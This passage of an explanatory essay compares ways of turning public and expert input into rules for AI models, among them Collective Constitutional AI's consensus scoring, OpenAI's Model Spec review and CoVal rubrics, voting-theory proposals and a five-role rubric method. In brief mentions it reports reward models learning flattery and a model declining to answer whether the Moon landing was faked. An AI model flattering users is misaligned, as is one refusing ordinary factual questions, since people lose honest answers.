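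The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant. For example, they rejected "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model couldn't do so. This practical objection would be weaker for a model that can send emails. Removing the statement meant the constitution would not address the issue, whatever the public thought.

Huang and colleagues then ranked the statements by a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the estimated chance that a member of the first group would agree with it, multiplied by the estimated chance that a member of the second group would.

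Suppose one group makes up 65% of participants. If 98% of this group and 70% of the other support a rule, it has 88% support overall, but its score is only 0.69. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second rule would qualify. A minority group could therefore block a rule that the majority wanted, but it couldn't add one that the majority opposed, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a law paper, is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule.

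This is a sensible way to write rules that everyone must share, but it is less suitable for finding attributes that groups could weight differently, because it removes the ones they disagree about most. More than half of the 275 statements scored too low to be included, although most had a clear majority for or against them.

Huang and colleagues, not the public, chose the cut-off. They counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution and kept the same number, partly because they thought a constitution of similar length was more likely to work with their training method. They also merged similar statements by hand so that repetition wouldn't give an idea extra weight. Anthropic's constitution had no such safeguard, and the word "harmless" appears in it six times.

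#### What the public constitution changed

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used.

The models did about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and human raters found them similarly helpful. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. When asked whether the Moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model declined to answer.

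On a test based on opinion polls, however, the public model scored two to three points lower than the other model at matching the views of every American political group. Huang and colleagues think this is because it refused more often to give opinions. If so, the result is consistent with the constitution, since people may want a chatbot to be impartial rather than repeat their views.

None of these tests directly measured whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow individual principles. Participants helped choose the attributes but didn't say how to weigh them when principles conflict. Huang and colleagues left those trade-offs to the model.

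#### Comparing people's choices with the Model Spec

OpenAI's participants each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen because people might reasonably disagree about the best answer. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored criteria that OpenAI had written and added criteria of their own. They didn't read the Model Spec or vote on its rules. All of them could read English, and about a third lived in the United States.

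OpenAI also had a language model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with participants' about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure partly reflects how the model interpreted the Spec, which OpenAI acknowledges is open to different readings. Earlier training on human preferences had probably influenced that interpretation.

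OpenAI used two methods to turn the gaps into proposals. In one, a language model suggested changes to the Model Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a language model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed some things the automated method missed, for example that people would want the model to recognise an indirect sign of suicidal intent.

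OpenAI's internal reviewers then accepted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that the rankings couldn't capture, such as whether looser rules would allow manipulation on a large scale. This concern is reasonable, because people who rank answers to a single prompt don't see what would happen if millions of users could make the same request. But the internal review also meant that the public had no final say. OpenAI didn't show participants its final proposals, so it can't be sure that the changes match what they meant.

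In January 2026, OpenAI researchers released a follow-up dataset, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which pairs contested prompts with rubrics, or lists of explicit criteria for judging an answer. The rubrics come from the public and are meant to show why people prefer an answer, as well as which one they prefer. Scores based on the rubrics predicted rankings that the researchers had held out, and revealed differences between models in the GPT-5 family. CoVal is a resource for research, and its release didn't itself change how ChatGPT behaves.

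### Principles as voters and models as authors

Both companies made many decisions about how to combine people's input. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that developers should base such decisions on voting theory. For example, developers could select participants the way organisers select citizens' assemblies, or let the people affected elect representatives. Several people could then rank the same answers, and developers could combine the rankings with an explicit voting rule before training.

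They also suggest treating principles as the voters. People would rank answers and justify each ranking by how well the answers satisfy principles from a fixed list. The system would learn to score answers on each principle separately, then learn how to combine the scores. This is close to a weighted sum of named attributes, although the scores could be combined in another way. The list could come from an earlier public process such as Collective Constitutional AI.

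If each principle gets one vote, splitting a principle in two gives it a second vote. Voting theorists call a rule false-name-proof if nobody can gain by voting from several accounts, and a similar requirement would be useful for principles. Conitzer and colleagues recommend a better-known requirement for chatbots, independence of clones, which protects against near-copies of an answer. It wouldn't prevent the change of winner in the safety example, where the answers stay the same and only the list of attributes grows.

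Another problem with a public vote on the weights is that people could exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, someone thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 but expects two other people to give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, this person lowers the average from 5 to 4, closer to their own view. The median would remove this incentive, since it would be 6 either way.

#### Five roles, one model

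A language model can also write the list, without a public process. Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Voices, One Reward*, ask a model to write criteria for each prompt in five roles: user, expert in the subject, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model usually writes three to seven yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria.

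The method removes a criterion only if its wording exactly matches an earlier one, so near-copies each add to the score. In an example from Fu and colleagues, a user asks for the investment strategy and history of every company on the NASDAQ stock exchange, and the nine criteria shown have a total weight of 25. Three of them, each with a weight of 3, reward an answer for recognising that the request is too broad or for offering a method instead of a full list. Together these three make up 36% of the score, but they would make up 16% if they were merged into one criterion with a weight of 3.

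Fu and colleagues deliberately kept similar criteria separate. They argue that when several roles raise similar points, the repetition can show that the point is important, and that asking a model to merge criteria would introduce another source of bias. Huang and colleagues merged similar statements, since participants may repeat an idea only because they haven't seen that someone else already submitted it.

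Repetition is better evidence of importance when the authors are independent. Here one model plays all five roles, so they may repeat one another because of the model's habits. Exact matching also still involves a judgment about duplicates, since it treats any difference in wording as a new idea.

The roles did improve accuracy. With GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, the method chose the right answer on RewardBench-2 74.5% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the best method that used a single role. A small model trained with the resulting scores also did slightly better on two tests of open-ended answers. These benchmarks don't show whether the "user" role's criteria match what real users want. Researchers could test this more directly with CoVal by comparing criteria from the five roles with criteria from people for the same prompts.

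### Experts, the public or learned features

No method reliably covers everything people care about. Experts and members of the public both leave out things that don't occur to them, and the public participants have only a few minutes to think. Only nine of the replies collected by Freedman and colleagues said that a criminal record should count, but the researchers suspect that more people would have agreed if asked directly. Ordinary people can also add things that a company's list largely left out, as they did with the public constitution's emphasis on accessibility.

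Learned features can reveal preferences people wouldn't think to mention, such as the divide between prose and lists in Community Alignment. But they can pick up some that people wouldn't defend. Reward models can learn flattery and errors in the training labels, as Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*. Their method translates a trained reward model into readable rubrics, so people could at least object to what it has learned.

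People who are asked directly can say what should not count, which they can't do by comparing cases. Most people in the kidney study considered race an unacceptable basis for priority, so the researchers left it out of the comparisons. Race might help to predict past decisions, and nothing would exclude it from the features a system learned from them. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* points out that written rules are also easier for outsiders to debate than the hidden features of a reward model.

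Public participation doesn't make a list legitimate if the organisers can change it freely afterwards. Huang and colleagues published their data and code, so critics can see the effects of moderation and merging. OpenAI also released participants' responses, but made the final decisions in an internal review. It says the automated parts of its process raise a concern about legitimacy because they can be harder for people to interpret.

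Cost is a weaker reason to exclude the public than it might seem. Freedman and colleagues paid participants $85 for the first survey and $289 for the second, not counting the researchers' time. Interviews like those by Keswani and colleagues cost at least $20 per person and take much longer to analyse, but they can reveal that people mean different things by "dependents". The five-role method needs no participants, only five model requests per prompt and a yes-or-no judgment of each answer on each criterion.

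Developers can combine these methods by using learned features and model-written rubrics to find attributes that the public overlooked, and asking experts to check factual claims. Members of the public could then approve, reject or redefine each attribute after judging some real cases. Before using the list, developers could merge near-duplicates, recalculate the scores and show participants which decisions changed.
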